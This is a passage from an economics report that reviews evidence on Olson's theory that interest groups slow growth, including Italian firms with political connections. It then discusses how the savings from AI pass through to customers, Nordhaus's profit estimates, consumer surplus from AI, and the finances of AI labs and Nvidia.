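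Interest groups elsewhere in Europe did not behave as Olson supposed either. *Interest associations and economic growth* (Unger and van Waarden, 1999) reports the ages of 331 business associations in nine countries. In 1985 the average West German association was 67 years old and the average British one 58. The paper treats an association as continuous with its direct predecessors, so one that the Nazis dissolved and its members later refounded counts as old. This method favors finding continuity, but if the same firms can regroup within a few years, dissolving their association does not break up the interest group in the way Olson's argument requires.

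War also led businesses to form associations. Dutch businesses founded 279 national trade associations between 1915 and 1919, compared with 100 in the previous five years, and the numbers rose sharply in Canada and the United States too. Governments wanted industry bodies that could help organise production for the war.

The number of groups did not keep growing in peacetime either. Britain had about a quarter as many trade unions in 1985 as at the peak in 1920, mostly because unions merged. The average union grew from 1,341 members in the 1890s to nearly 27,000 in the early 1980s. Part of Olson's theory is consistent with this, since a few large unions are closer to his encompassing organisations than many small ones are. But counting groups would not show whether their power had fallen.

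Unger and van Waarden go further and argue that associations can raise growth by solving problems that markets handle badly. For example, a firm that pays to train apprentices may lose them to a rival that trains nobody, so every firm trains too few. An association can fix this by making all its members either train or pay. It could also use its power over training to keep newcomers out, and both effects can occur at once.

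### The age of American states

American states share a currency, a federal government and a common market, so they are easier to compare than Germany and Britain. Olson ran regressions on the states and found that older states had more union members and grew more slowly, and that states with more union members had slower income growth.

The result depends partly on how Olson measured a state's age. Heckelman explains that Olson dated most states from statehood but the former Confederate states from the end of the Civil War, reasoning that Reconstruction had rebuilt their institutions. Georgia, one of the original thirteen states, therefore counts as younger than Ohio, which joined the union in 1803. Southern states were also poor and had low wages, and either fact could explain why they grew quickly in the 1960s, the decade Olson studied.

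Oates and Wallis (1988), in *Does Economic Sclerosis Set in With Age?*, repeated the exercise with data covering the twentieth century and found no convincing evidence that older states grow more slowly, other things being equal. Younger states also tended to have relatively large governments, the opposite of what one might expect if older states had more groups demanding favours.

Migration was the biggest problem in testing Olson's hypothesis. A state's income grows when people move in, and Americans moved in large numbers to younger states. Their moves are part of Olson's effect if they left because coalitions had stifled the job market at home, but not if they wanted cheaper land or warmer winters. Oates and Wallis could support the hypothesis only by attributing all migration to the forces Olson described, which is an extreme assumption.

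Political scientists objected that Olson's regressions left out the groups themselves. In *Interest Group Politics and Economic Growth in the U.S. States*, Gray and Lowery (1988) argued that the tests skipped the causal chain in his theory, in which stability produces groups, groups change policy, and policy slows growth. They built a fuller model with new measures of group influence, applied it to the late 1970s and early 1980s, and found influences quite unlike those Olson expected. In *How much do interest groups influence state economic growth?* (1989), Paul Brace and Youssef Cohen replied that this model exaggerated the role of group size and left out important outside causes of growth, and Gray and Lowery defended it. Both sides used data on a few dozen states over a few years, and with so little data the choice of control variables can determine the result.

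A later study with more data, Cole (2014), *Short- and long-term growth effects of special interest groups*, followed 48 states from 1975 to 2004 and measured group strength by the share of workers in unions. Growth rose with union membership up to 15.8% of workers and fell beyond that point, and the full effect took about eight years to appear. This is consistent with the idea that some organisation helps growth but too much hurts it. However, union membership does not measure how organised doctors, lawyers or car dealers are, and the turning point may reflect how unions affect wages more than how lobbies affect laws.

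Business lobbies may well push policy in a different direction from the one Olson feared. *Special interest groups, political parties, and economic growth in the United States*, a dissertation on the fifty states in the late 1980s, found that states with more business groups tended to have fewer policies it classed as harmful to growth. This finding depends heavily on that classification. If a lobby wins its members both a tax cut and a barrier to entry, the two policies have opposite effects on growth, and a list of anti-growth policies may include only one of them.

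### Counting groups across countries

Most cross-country tests used stand-ins for interest groups, such as the number of years since a country's last upheaval. Wilson, Coates and Heckelman (2007), in *Special-Interest Groups and Growth*, counted the groups themselves in 86 countries at two points in time, which gave 169 observations. Countries with more groups grew more slowly, as did their capital stock and productivity. The productivity result matters most for AI because Olson claimed that coalitions delay new technology.

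In *Special-Interest Groups and Volatility* (Wilson, Heckelman and Coates, 2007), which covers 108 countries, the same researchers reported that growth was steadier where there were more interest groups. Groups that slow every decision may also slow bad ones, so a country could be giving up some growth in return for fewer crises. Another explanation is that rich, stable countries have many associations, as well as steady growth and less room for catch-up growth. Researchers can adjust for income, but income, stability and organised groups have risen together for so long that their effects are hard to separate.

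*Macroeconomic, Political and Institutional Factors of Economic Growth* (Zhorayev and He, 2022) covers the most countries of any test published since 2020. Zhorayev and He related growth between 2001 and 2018 in 187 countries to how long each had been a democracy before 2000, so that the cause came before the effect. Their findings do not fully support Olson. The most robust pattern was that poorer countries grew faster, which is also the simplest rival explanation for growth in post-war Germany and the American South. When they added a measure of how well a country's economic institutions fit together, missing data cut the sample to 16 countries, too few to say much about interest groups.

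Reviews of this literature cautiously support Olson's theory. Heckelman reviewed more than 50 works, both regressions and narrative histories of single nations, and judged the theory "generally but certainly not universally supported". Support did not depend on the method, the kind of journal or where the authors worked. Heckelman had written some of the tests in this literature, and a tally counts careful and careless studies equally. Still, a baseless theory would probably not have found majority support across so many methods.

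In *Special Interest Groups and Growth*, Hager (2020) used a meta-regression, which treats each published estimate as a data point, to examine how results vary with the features of the studies. Hager concluded that the theory is too broad and complex to test with econometric methods, and that testing it properly requires looking at the institutions that surround the groups.

### Why the tests are weak

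Pryor (1987), in *Testing Olson*, had already called the literature "far from a satisfactory test". The main problem was measuring how strong a country's interest groups are and how much of society they include. No statistical office publishes data on the power of lobbies, so researchers use the age of a democracy, union membership or a directory of associations as proxies.

A poor measure can hide a real effect. Let *s* be the true strength of interest groups and β its effect on growth. A researcher sees only *m* = *s* + *e*, where *e* is random error. A regression of growth on *m* then gives, on average,

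β × Var(*s*) / (Var(*s*) + Var(*e*)).

If the error in a measure of interest-group strength varies as much as the true strength does, the estimated effect is half the real one. Groups that lower a country's growth by 1 percentage point a year would appear to lower it by half a point, which may be indistinguishable from zero in a small sample. *Consistent Estimates of the Impact of Special Interest Groups on Economic Growth* (Heckelman 2000) makes this argument and corrects for the error with instrumental variables, using only the part of the measure that another indicator with unrelated errors can predict. The correction increased the estimated harm from interest groups.

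The correction assumes that the errors are random, and many are not. American unions were strong in states with old heavy industry. If those states grew slowly because foreign steel became cheaper, the estimate would attribute some of the effect of imports to unions and be too large. So a weak measure can understate or overstate the damage, and outsiders cannot easily tell which has happened in a particular study.

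Age is a particularly bad stand-in for the strength of interest groups because it rises by one every year whatever the lobbies are doing, and it rises along with wealth, education and the share of the population over 65. Olson's theory also allows for old countries with harmless groups, such as the broad federations of Sweden in the 1960s, so a regression on age groups together countries that he expected to differ.

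Slow growth may also cause lobbying. A steel industry that loses sales to imports, for example, has a new reason to lobby for limits on them. *A Quiet Revolution in State Lobbying* (2021) finds that the growth of American state governments also helps explain the growth of lobbying in state capitals, although the effect of spending on the number of groups was not visible in most individual states. A political scientist writing for LSE (2019) raised a more basic objection, that nations may be too different to belong in one data set.

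The country and state tests are consistent with interest groups moderately slowing growth, and some are consistent with no slowing. None of this is evidence against Olson, but the tests can't be used to reliably estimate how much growth a given coalition destroys.

### Italian firms and their politicians

Data on individual firms avoid several of these problems, because a researcher can compare firms in the same industry, region and year. Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti (2023), in *Connecting to Power*, matched Italian records of employment, company accounts and patents with the register of local politicians from 1993 to 2014. Many Italian councillors and mayors keep ordinary jobs while in office, and a firm counts as connected in any year it employs at least one of them. Employing a local politician can help a firm because local governments issue permits and licences and run most of the bureaucracy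 that firms deal with.

About 4.5% of firms in the average industry were politically connected, but they employed a third of all workers. Among firms with more than 100 staff, 45% were connected. In 63% of cases, a firm gained its first connection when someone who already worked there took office, so firms did not deliberately seek every connection. But politicians earned more than their colleagues in the same firm, and the gap grew with their political rank.

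When Akcigit and colleagues ranked the firms in each market by size, the largest firm had the most politicians per 100 white-collar workers and the fewest patents. They call this main finding a leadership paradox. Among firms of the same size, those that employed a high-ranking politician, such as a mayor, had about a 24% lower risk of closing in any year than those with no politician.

Large firms also patent less for their size in the United States, so political connections may not be the reason that Italian leaders innovate little. The paradox shows which firms have connections, but not how those connections affect them.

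Close elections give better evidence on that question. When a party wins a town by a handful of votes, luck largely determines the result, and therefore which firms employ a politician from the winning side. Of 36,513 municipal elections, 2,395 had a margin of 2 points or less. In the closest races, the party already in office won about half the time, as expected by chance. In the year after a close election, firms that employed a politician from the winning side increased employment by about 4 percentage points more than firms that employed one from the losing side. Before the election, the two groups had been growing at similar rates.

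Part of that gap probably comes from losses at firms linked to politicians who narrowly lost. These firms did worse than firms linked to politicians who lost badly, perhaps because they had hired staff for a permit or contract that never came.

Labour productivity, the value a firm adds per worker, did not clearly rise when the politician won. The estimate was a fall of 1.3 points, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 7 to a gain of nearly 5, so the close elections alone cannot rule out a modest improvement. The wider sample gives a more precise estimate in the same direction. With size, age and industry held constant, connected firms added jobs 3 points a year faster than unconnected firms, but their labour productivity grew 1.4 points more slowly.

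Akcigit and colleagues explain these results with a model in which red tape works like a tax that connected firms avoid. Suppose an established firm can make a product for 100 euros and a newcomer can make it for 92. If red tape adds 10% to both firms' costs, the newcomer wins because its cost is 101.20 euros and the established firm's is 110. If the established firm employs a councillor who gets its paperwork through, its cost falls to 100 and the newcomer loses. Customers pay less than they would if both firms faced red tape, but the better technology stays out of the market, and the country loses any improvements that would have followed from it.

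The data fit this account in some respects. Connected firms were more common in industries with more newspaper coverage of licences and bureaucracy, but not in industries that sold more to the state. An earlier study by Cingano and Pinotti of Italian manufacturers with at least 50 employees found that connected firms gained mainly from public purchasing, so connections may pay off differently for large manufacturers than for other firms.

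Markets where the share of connected firms was 10 percentage points higher had about 12% lower labour productivity and fewer new firms. These are correlations, and heavy regulation could lead to both more connections and fewer new firms. The published version concludes that, for Italy as a whole, the losses from slower growth and from keeping workers in less productive firms outweigh the gains from connections. That conclusion requires more assumptions than the comparison of firms does.

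This evidence supports Olson's mechanism more strongly than the country tests do, but it is narrower, because each Italian firm had its own councillor and did not need a coalition. Italy also had unusually heavy bureaucracy and a major corruption scandal at the start of the period, and the effect may be smaller where permits are quicker to get.

### Applying the evidence to AI

These tests all cover years in which the cost of most work changed slowly, but the cost of delaying an improvement depends on its size. Suppose a profession charges customers 100 million dollars a year and its association delays a new method by five years. If the method saves 2%, the delay costs 10 million dollars. If it saves 90%, the delay costs 450 million. A coalition whose effect was too small to show up in growth figures before 2020 could be expensive now, even if it is no more powerful.

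A large enough saving can also overcome the weaker kind of protection. In the Italian example, the newcomer lost because its technology was only 8% cheaper and the red tape cost 10%. If AI let the newcomer make the product for 10 euros, red tape would raise that to 11, and the established firm's councillor could not protect the firm. Only a rule that bans the AI product, or requires the old producers' involvement in every sale as the mandatory lease review does, would still hold the newcomer back. Akcigit and colleagues considered whether incumbents use politicians to block entry outright, but had no direct evidence on it. Their estimates are therefore more informative about modest improvements than about a 90% fall in costs.

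Akcigit and colleagues cite Comin and Hobijn (2009), who found that lobbying slows the adoption of a new technology when the country already uses a close predecessor, whose owners and workers can object. This suggests that AI should face more opposition when it replaces work that existing professions already do, such as checking leases, preparing tax returns or reading scans, than when it does work that nobody did before, such as checking the leases that clients used to leave unchecked.

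The German case suggests that a shock may not dislodge interest groups by itself. Rules that protected pharmacies and crafts in the 1930s survived defeat, foreign occupation and a new currency. Cheap AI puts a different kind of pressure on a profession by offering customers an alternative, but it leaves the association, its members and the statute in place.

New firms may also adapt to a protected market instead of opening it up. In Italian markets with more connected firms, fewer new firms entered, and those that did were more likely to employ a politician from the start. Akcigit and colleagues could not tell whether entrants copied the incumbents or both were reacting to the same regulations. In either case, an entrant that employs a politician has less reason to want those regulations removed.

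## How competition passes gains on to customers

In the Italian example, red tape kept out a newcomer whose technology was 8% cheaper. Where nothing protects established firms, a cheaper method spreads from firm to firm and the price falls with the cost. Economists call the share of a cost change that shows up in the price "pass-through". If AI cuts the cost of a lease check by $90 and the price falls by $60, pass-through is two thirds, and the firms that do the checks keep the other $30.

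### How a saving reaches the price

The first law firm to use the AI system can charge 95 dollars a task while its rivals still charge 100, and take as many clients as it can handle. Since each task costs it 10 dollars, it keeps 85. That profit gives its rivals a reason to copy the method, and each firm that copies it has a reason to undercut the others.

The price falls to the new cost only when the firms using AI can serve every client. Suppose ten firms of equal size do all the checks, and clients need all ten. If nine adopt AI and one does not, clients still have to pay the tenth firm 100 dollars a check, so the nine can charge the same and earn 90 dollars on each. Once the nine can take on the tenth firm's work, the price falls to the new cost. This should happen sooner with AI than it did with looms or steel mills, because a law firm can serve more clients without building anything,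 as long as AI companies have enough compute to sell.

A seller without rivals also passes on part of a saving. Suppose a hundred buyers value a product at amounts spread evenly from 0 to 100 dollars, and one company makes it for 60 dollars. Its most profitable price is 80 dollars. If its cost falls to 20 dollars, its most profitable price falls to 60 dollars, because the profit from extra sales now outweighs the loss from charging less. The price has dropped by half as much as the cost. The share passed on depends on how much buyers value the product, and it can be much lower. The sole supplier of lease checks, for example, gave clients 10 dollars of a 90 dollar saving.

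Buyers can get the savings sooner if they know what the work costs. The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026) describes how the international arm of KPMG, one of the world's largest auditors, told its own auditor, Grant Thornton UK, that AI should make the audit cheaper, and threatened to leave. The fee fell 14%, from 416,000 dollars in 2024 to 357,000 in 2025. KPMG also argued that its books were simple and that Grant Thornton already knew them, so AI may not explain the whole cut. Few clients know as much about audit costs as KPMG, and a survey of the European market found that average audit fees rose in every country but one in the previous year.

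For competition to pass gains on to customers, sellers also have to see one another's prices. *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?* (2026) describes an algorithmic pricing experiment that varied how quickly firms learned what their rivals charged. In one treatment the paper highlights, firms cut prices by less than their costs had fallen. The experiment tested only one size of cost reduction, so it can't show how much of their savings firms pass on in general.

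### Nordhaus's estimate

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the Yale economist William Nordhaus used half a century of American data to estimate how much of the savings from innovations the innovators keep. He measured this as Schumpeterian profits, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, which are profits above a normal return on investment and risk. A company that only earns back the cost of training its model, plus ordinary interest, has made none.

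The model starts with an industry in which every firm has the same method. A unit costs C₀ to make, and competition holds the price at C₀. An innovator then finds a method that costs C₁ and keeps a fraction α of the saving. This fraction is the appropriability ratio, and the new price is

P₁ = C₁ + α(C₀ − C₁).

Suppose a product costs 100 dollars to make, a new method cuts that to 98, and α, the share of the saving the innovator keeps, is 7%. The price falls to 98.14 dollars, so the innovator keeps 14 cents of the 2 dollar saving and customers gain the other 1.86 dollars.

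The innovator's 14 cents shrinks as patents expire, rivals imitate the method and better products arrive. Nordhaus assumes it shrinks at a steady rate λ, so after θ years the innovator keeps αe^(−λθ) of the original saving. If λ is 20% a year, the 14 cents falls to about 5 cents after five years and 2 cents after ten.

New methods keep arriving in the meantime, so an industry has profits from many past savings at once. If costs fall at a rate h each year, the saving made θ years ago was h times the cost at that time, which was higher than today's cost by a factor of e^(hθ). Adding up what innovators still keep from every past saving, as a fraction of today's cost, gives the margin of price over cost:

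μ = ∫₀^∞ αe^(−λθ) · he^(hθ) dθ = αh/(λ − h).

Nordhaus estimated α from official figures for American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001, by checking whether income from capital rose, relative to costs, when productivity grew faster. In one version with annual figures, an extra percentage point of productivity growth was associated with a margin about 0.4 points higher. When h is small, the formula makes that slope roughly α/λ, so the data determine only the ratio of α to λ. Nordhaus set λ at 20% a year, in line with evidence on how long firms keep paying to renew patents, which makes α about 8% in this version. Eight versions gave values from 5.9% to 10.4%, and Nordhaus took about 7% as the central estimate.

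The 7% is the innovator's share in the first year only. A method that saves society 1 dollar in its first year keeps saving money after everyone has copied it, and in Nordhaus's calculation the saving grows with the economy at 3% a year. Discounted at 10% a year, the total saving is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.03), or about 14.30 dollars today. The innovator's part starts at 7 cents and also grows with the economy, but it fades by 20% a year, so it is worth 0.07/(0.10 − 0.03 + 0.20), or about 26 cents.

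That is 1.8% of the total. If α is 8.3%, the average of the eight estimates, the same calculation gives innovators 2.2% of the gains from innovation, which is the figure Nordhaus reports. His other estimates of the share range from 1.3% to 3.3%. Schumpeterian profits were only 3.8% of all corporate profits over the period.

### If productivity grows faster

AI might raise productivity growth well above anything in Nordhaus's data. The table applies the formula to faster growth, with α held at 7%. The middle column uses Nordhaus's decay rate, and the columns on either side show what happens if innovators' profits last longer or fade sooner.

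| Productivity growth a year | Margin if λ is 15% | Margin if λ is 20% | Margin if λ is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 3% | 1.8% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 14% | 7% | 2.3% |

With Nordhaus's decay rate, the margin is about twelve times as large when productivity grows 10% a year as when it grows 1.5%, although growth is only about seven times as fast. Faster growth brings more cost savings each year, and it also makes profits on older savings larger relative to current costs, which have fallen further since those savings were made. Nordhaus's upper limit on the margin, α, holds only while productivity grows less than half as fast as innovators' profits fade. When growth reaches the decay rate, λ, the formula no longer gives a finite answer.

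Customers would still get most of the gain. At 10% growth, a product that costs 100 dollars to make today would cost about 37 in ten years and sell for about 39. But in an economy of 30 trillion dollars a year, even a margin of 0.6% on cost is about 170 billion dollars a year, and a margin of 7% is nearly 2 trillion. Whoever received that income could spend much of it on politics even as customers became better off.

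AI could raise or lower λ. Nordhaus thought information was hard to profit from because it is cheap to copy. Imitating the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, his example, once took many scholars and editors, whereas by 2004 some internet encyclopedias were free. But Rinehart (2026) points out in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* that AI differs from ordinary software because every answer uses chip time and power. A rival that copied a model would still need data centres to sell it, so companies that already own data centres could keep their profits for longer.

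### Limits of the estimate

Nordhaus assumed the value of λ. When he tried to estimate it together with α, some of the decay rates came out negative, which makes no sense. Published estimates of the decay rate for research spending range from 10% to 25% a year. This uncertainty has a fairly small effect on the historical result, because a lower λ goes with a lower α. In the version with annual figures, halving λ to 10% halves α to 3.9%, but the innovators' share of all gains falls only from about 2.0% to 1.6%, because the smaller profits last longer. The results for fast growth are more sensitive to λ. With λ at 10%, the formula breaks down once productivity grows by 10% a year.

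The model is also meant for small innovations. When a method cuts costs by 2%, sales barely change, so Nordhaus could estimate the total gain by multiplying the saving per unit by the old quantity. When AI cuts the cost of a lease check by 90%, clients may order 50% more, and both the innovator and the customers gain more than this formula gives. The innovator's most profitable price may also be well below the old cost. In the example of the hundred buyers, a seller with a cost of 20 dollars would earn the most by charging 60, even if the old method cost 80.

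Industries differ widely around this average. Farmers and the makers of their machinery had rapid productivity growth without high profits, while drug companies seem to keep a substantial part of a new medicine's value while it is under patent. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) gives weather forecasting as another example, where the knowledge is public and nobody can charge for it. If inventors in some industry kept half of each saving at first, and that share fell by 10% a year, productivity growth of 2% would give them a margin of 12.5%, about sixteen times the margin from Nordhaus's central figures at the same growth rate.

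Nordhaus also concludes that consumers received most of the remaining gains, but his method does not measure what they received. It measures only capital income that rises with productivity. The extra pay a lease reviewer earns because of licensing would count as a labour cost, and a monopoly profit that stayed the same every year would be absorbed by the regression's constant. Innovators could therefore have kept only 2.2% even in a country where professions took a large part of every saving as higher pay. The estimate is strong evidence that inventors rarely hold on to the gains for long, but weaker evidence that organised incumbents do not capture them.

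Investors have overestimated before how much of the gains from innovation companies can keep. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) worked through an example in which computing, software and communications made up 5% of the American economy and their productivity suddenly began to grow by 15% a year. If entrepreneurs kept most of the resulting gains for a long time, their companies would be worth $5.8 trillion more, close to the actual rise in such shares between 1995 and 2000. If they kept 7%, the increase would be $410 billion. Nordhaus extended the estimates to major industries, reached the same conclusion, and blamed the share bubble on the alchemist fallacy, which overlooks that someone who learned to make gold would be rich only until other people learned it too.

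### What users say AI is worth to them

The average for 1948 to 2001 doesn't measure who is gaining from AI now. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the customers' share directly by surveying American adults who use AI tools. They collected 1,491 usable responses in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, for a month in exchange for a sum picked at random from seven amounts ranging from $1 to $500.

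The share of people who refuse each amount traces a demand curve. The median valuation is the amount that half of users would accept. The mean is the area under the curve, cut off at $500 because nobody was offered more. A person who gives up a paid subscription also stops paying for it, so the answers measure consumer surplus.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean valuation (dollars a month) | 98 | 124.50 |
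| Median valuation (dollars a month) | 3.39 | 11.40 |
| Users (millions) | 98.8 | 115.3 |
| Consumer surplus (billions of dollars a year) | 116 | 172 |

The yearly total is the mean multiplied by twelve months and by the number of users, which comes from a separate survey of AI adoption. The paper's text also gives the 2025 median as $2.27, but both figures are a few dollars. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* uses a third survey, of 2,000 people, to estimate the total at $183 billion in July 2026, 58% more than a year earlier. The value per user fell slightly between March and July, so the growth in those months came from new users. The fall may be because people who adopt a technology late have less use for it.

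### Whether users keep most of the gain

In a 2025 newspaper article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Collis and Brynjolfsson put consumer surplus for 2024 at 97 billion dollars and the American generative-AI revenue of OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google at about 7 billion. In *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, Collis used these figures to calculate a consumer share of about 93% and compared it with Nordhaus's result. The 2026 paper makes a similar comparison, using worldwide consumer revenue of 14.2 billion dollars in 2025.

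The obvious reason to doubt the March 2026 estimate of 172 billion dollars a year is the gap between the mean and median valuations. If every user valued AI at the median of 11.40 dollars a month, the total would be about 16 billion dollars a year. The mean is the right number for a total, which has to include the people who value AI most, but it depends heavily on their answers. On a curve with this mean and median, roughly two thirds of the mean comes from the part of each valuation above 100 dollars a month.

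Those answers are the hardest to trust. About 12% of users refused even 500 dollars. In the 2024 survey, 28.4% refused 55 dollars and 27.5% refused 150, so nearly tripling the offer made almost no difference. Some of these people may depend on AI for their living. Others may have said no without weighing the sum, because the offer was hypothetical. Hypothetical valuations are not always too high, though. For Facebook, Collis reports that valuations with real money at stake were 3.5 times the hypothetical ones.

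The comparison for households would still hold if the estimated mean were much too high. The mean would have to be only about 10 dollars a month, a twelfth of the estimate, for the American surplus to equal the 14.2 billion dollars that consumers spent worldwide. Even the median is higher than 10 dollars a month.

Sellers collect so little of the value measured by the survey partly because it covers the loss of every AI tool at once, and the average user has 2.6 of them. Someone who would want $124 to do without any AI tools might want very little to switch from ChatGPT to Gemini, and ChatGPT's owner can charge only for what that user would lose by switching.

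Investors may also be paying for some of the surplus. Suppose a subscription costs 30 dollars a month to run, sells for 20, and is worth 25 to its user. The survey would record a consumer surplus of 5 dollars, although investors lose 10 and society loses 5 overall. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* argues that the prices AI labs charge software developers look like those of sellers who put adoption ahead of short-term profit. If so, part of the surplus is a subsidy that shareholders will eventually want to end. How much surplus would remain depends on whether users could then switch to an equally good, cheaper product.

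Revenue has also grown quickly since the 2024 comparison. In *Full Transcript*, an interview published by excessreturnspod, Azeem Azhar, who studies the AI industry, estimated that the world outside China spent 110 billion dollars on generative AI in the year to June 2026. If Americans accounted for half of that, sellers' revenue would be about 23% of the sum of revenue and consumer surplus, compared with 7% in 2024. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because Azhar's figure includes what businesses pay, while the surveys do not count what businesses gain. They do show that the 2024 share is a poor guide to 2026.

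### When the customer is a business

Businesses account for most spending on AI. Atlanta Fed (2026) found that American firms spent 1,358 dollars per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend 2,068 in 2026, or about 280 billion dollars in all. This is far more than Azhar's figure for most of the world, so the two must count different things, but both are much larger than consumer spending on subscriptions. Households keep their own gains from AI, while a firm's gains can go to its customers, its owners or staff, or the companies that sell it AI.

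Competition among those sellers has been fierce. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis) uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many models, and finds that the price of a given level of model ability had fallen roughly a thousandfold. Open-source models, which anyone may run, cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones, and the leading models changed often. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that prices have fallen 600-fold since 2020, with a break in the trend in May 2024. Du thinks competition drove prices down more than technology did after the break, but a statistical test for such a break cannot identify its cause.

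Average prices, weighted by use, stayed roughly flat even as the price of a given level of ability fell, according to the abstract of a 2025 talk by Fradkin at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025). The likely reason is that buyers moved to better models as these appeared, so they got better quality instead of lower prices. Many also pay a premium to stay with closed models, which handled 80% of the use on OpenRouter at an average of six times the price of open ones (Nagle and Yue, 2025). OpenRouter is just under 1% of the market, and its users are probably more willing to switch than most because they can compare prices in one place.

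Cheaper AI does not always leave the firms that buy it better off. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) models a market in which lower computing costs can make firms compete harder on quality and spend more on adapting an AI model to their needs. The model's supplier may then charge them more to run it.

There is little evidence on what firms do with their savings from AI. Rinehart cites research that found adopting AI raised output per worker by about 4% across more than 12,000 European and American companies, with no clear effect in the smallest firms. Even if firms passed on a saving of that size in full, it would be hard to distinguish from ordinary inflation.

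*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) looks at large American companies from 2016 to 2025. Outside the technology sector, firms in the early stages of adopting AI had profit margins 2 to 3 points lower than firms that barely used it, while firms with the deepest adoption had margins 12.6 points higher. AI may not have caused all of the difference, because the firms that expected to gain the most may have adopted it most eagerly. One would also expect high margins before rivals copy a method, so the figure does not show whether these firms will keep the money.

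Among the professions, law has the most detailed evidence, and it suggests that better competition can even raise some prices. Suppose a prestigious firm has 100 clients and each job costs it 30 dollars. Sixty clients would pay up to 70 dollars and forty would pay up to 100. The firm charges 70, because it earns 4,000 dollars at that price and would earn only 2,800 at 100. Then a cheaper firm starts using AI and wins the sixty. The prestigious firm would now earn 1,600 dollars at the old price and 2,800 at 100, so it raises its price. The sixty clients who left are better off, but the prestigious firm and the forty who stayed are worse off.

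Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, develop a model of this kind and find American figures that fit it. Revenue at the 100 largest law firms grew by 13% in 2025. Billable hours rose by 0.1% and hourly rates by about 9% at the 50 of those firms with data. Hours at midsize firms, which charge less, grew by about 5% in the second half of the year.

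AI may not be the cause, because companies were already moving routine work to cheaper firms before generative AI, and average rates rise when only the most expensive work remains. But the figures are consistent with the banks' complaints that faster legal work had not lowered their bills.

Some customers are representing themselves instead of waiting for lawyers' fees to fall. Excluding prisoners' petitions, the share of American federal civil cases in which at least one side had no lawyer stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% from 2005 to 2022, then reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. Zhang and colleagues estimate a rise of 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' petitions in the same districts, or 5.7 after allowing for an earlier trend. The increase was largest in the kinds of case that require a long written complaint, and there was none in California's small-claims courts, which require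 only a one-page form.

The number of cases in which every side had a lawyer also grew, by 21% from 2022 to 2025, so some of the people representing themselves would probably not have gone to court before. Their cases, like the leases that clients used to leave unchecked, are gains that don't appear on any lawyer's bill. Not all of these cases are worth much, since complaints drafted with AI seem to be dismissed more often. Meanwhile, households spent 12% more on legal services in 2025, after inflation, than they would have if the trend of the 2010s had continued.

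## Who holds the scarce parts of the AI industry

In the legal example, an AI lease check costs 10 dollars, and competition among law firms passes the rest of the saving on to clients. The law firm pays the 10 dollars to a software company, which pays an AI lab, which pays to use computers whose chips other companies design and make. Part of the money covers wages, electricity and machinery. The rest is economic rent, which tends to go to the companies at whichever stage is hardest to copy or expand.

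Suppose one check uses 4 dollars of resources. Clients would order a million checks at that price, but the available chips can handle only 600,000, so the price settles at 10 dollars. If ten labs have equally good models, they will bid against each other for chips until the 6 dollars above cost, the economic rent, goes to whoever sells the chips. If chips are plentiful and only one lab has a model that can read a lease, that lab can keep the rent. If both are scarce, the lab and the chip seller have to bargain over it. Electricity is essential to every check but earns no rent where power is plentiful.

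### Where a dollar goes

A dollar spent on AI often goes first to an application firm, which adapts a lab's model to one kind of work and sells the result. Cursor does this for programmers and Spellbook for lawyers who review contracts. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes such firms' profit margins as persistently low and fragile. In the paper's economic model, a lab's next general model may do by itself what the application firm built on top of the last one, a problem the paper calls the Wrapper Trap. Spellbook moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic released a competing legal product, according to a Forbes report cited in Sacra's company profile *Anthropic*. Spellbook could switch only because another lab sold a good enough model.

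Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing gives an unusually detailed account of an AI lab's costs, though its quarterly figures are unaudited. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of 17.0 billion dollars and operating expenses of 17.5 billion between July and September 2026. Sacra puts compute and infrastructure at 9.9 billion of those expenses. For each dollar of revenue, Anthropic therefore spent 58 cents on compute and infrastructure and 45 cents on everything else, an operating loss of 3 cents. About 12 of the 45 cents were for matching employees' donations to charity. Excluding those donations and the shares it gives to staff, Anthropic reported a margin of 15%.

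OpenAI lost far more. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that the company took in about $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it spent about $2 for every dollar of revenue.

Labs rent most of their computers from cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These companies earn large profits, but mostly from older businesses. Tully (2025), in *Nvidia looked invincible. Now it's showing cracks*, calculated that the four biggest buyers of AI equipment (the three cloud providers and Meta) would spend at least 700 billion dollars on it over 2025 and 2026. To earn a 15% return, they would need an extra 105 billion a year in profit, on top of the roughly 350 billion they were earning from all their businesses. Smaller clouds that specialise in AI have to borrow more. CoreWeave, the largest of them, was paying over 8% on some of its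 loans in 2025, so its lenders also receive part of the money spent on AI.

The clearest profits are at Nvidia, the chip designer. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, it had revenue of 115.8 billion dollars and a net profit of 65.3 billion, up from 59.7 billion the previous quarter. About 25 cents of each dollar of sales went on making the products and 8 cents on research, staff and other operating expenses, leaving 67 cents of operating profit.

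| Billions of dollars | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: revenue | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Anthropic: compute and infrastructure | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Anthropic: operating profit or loss | 1.0 | −0.6 |
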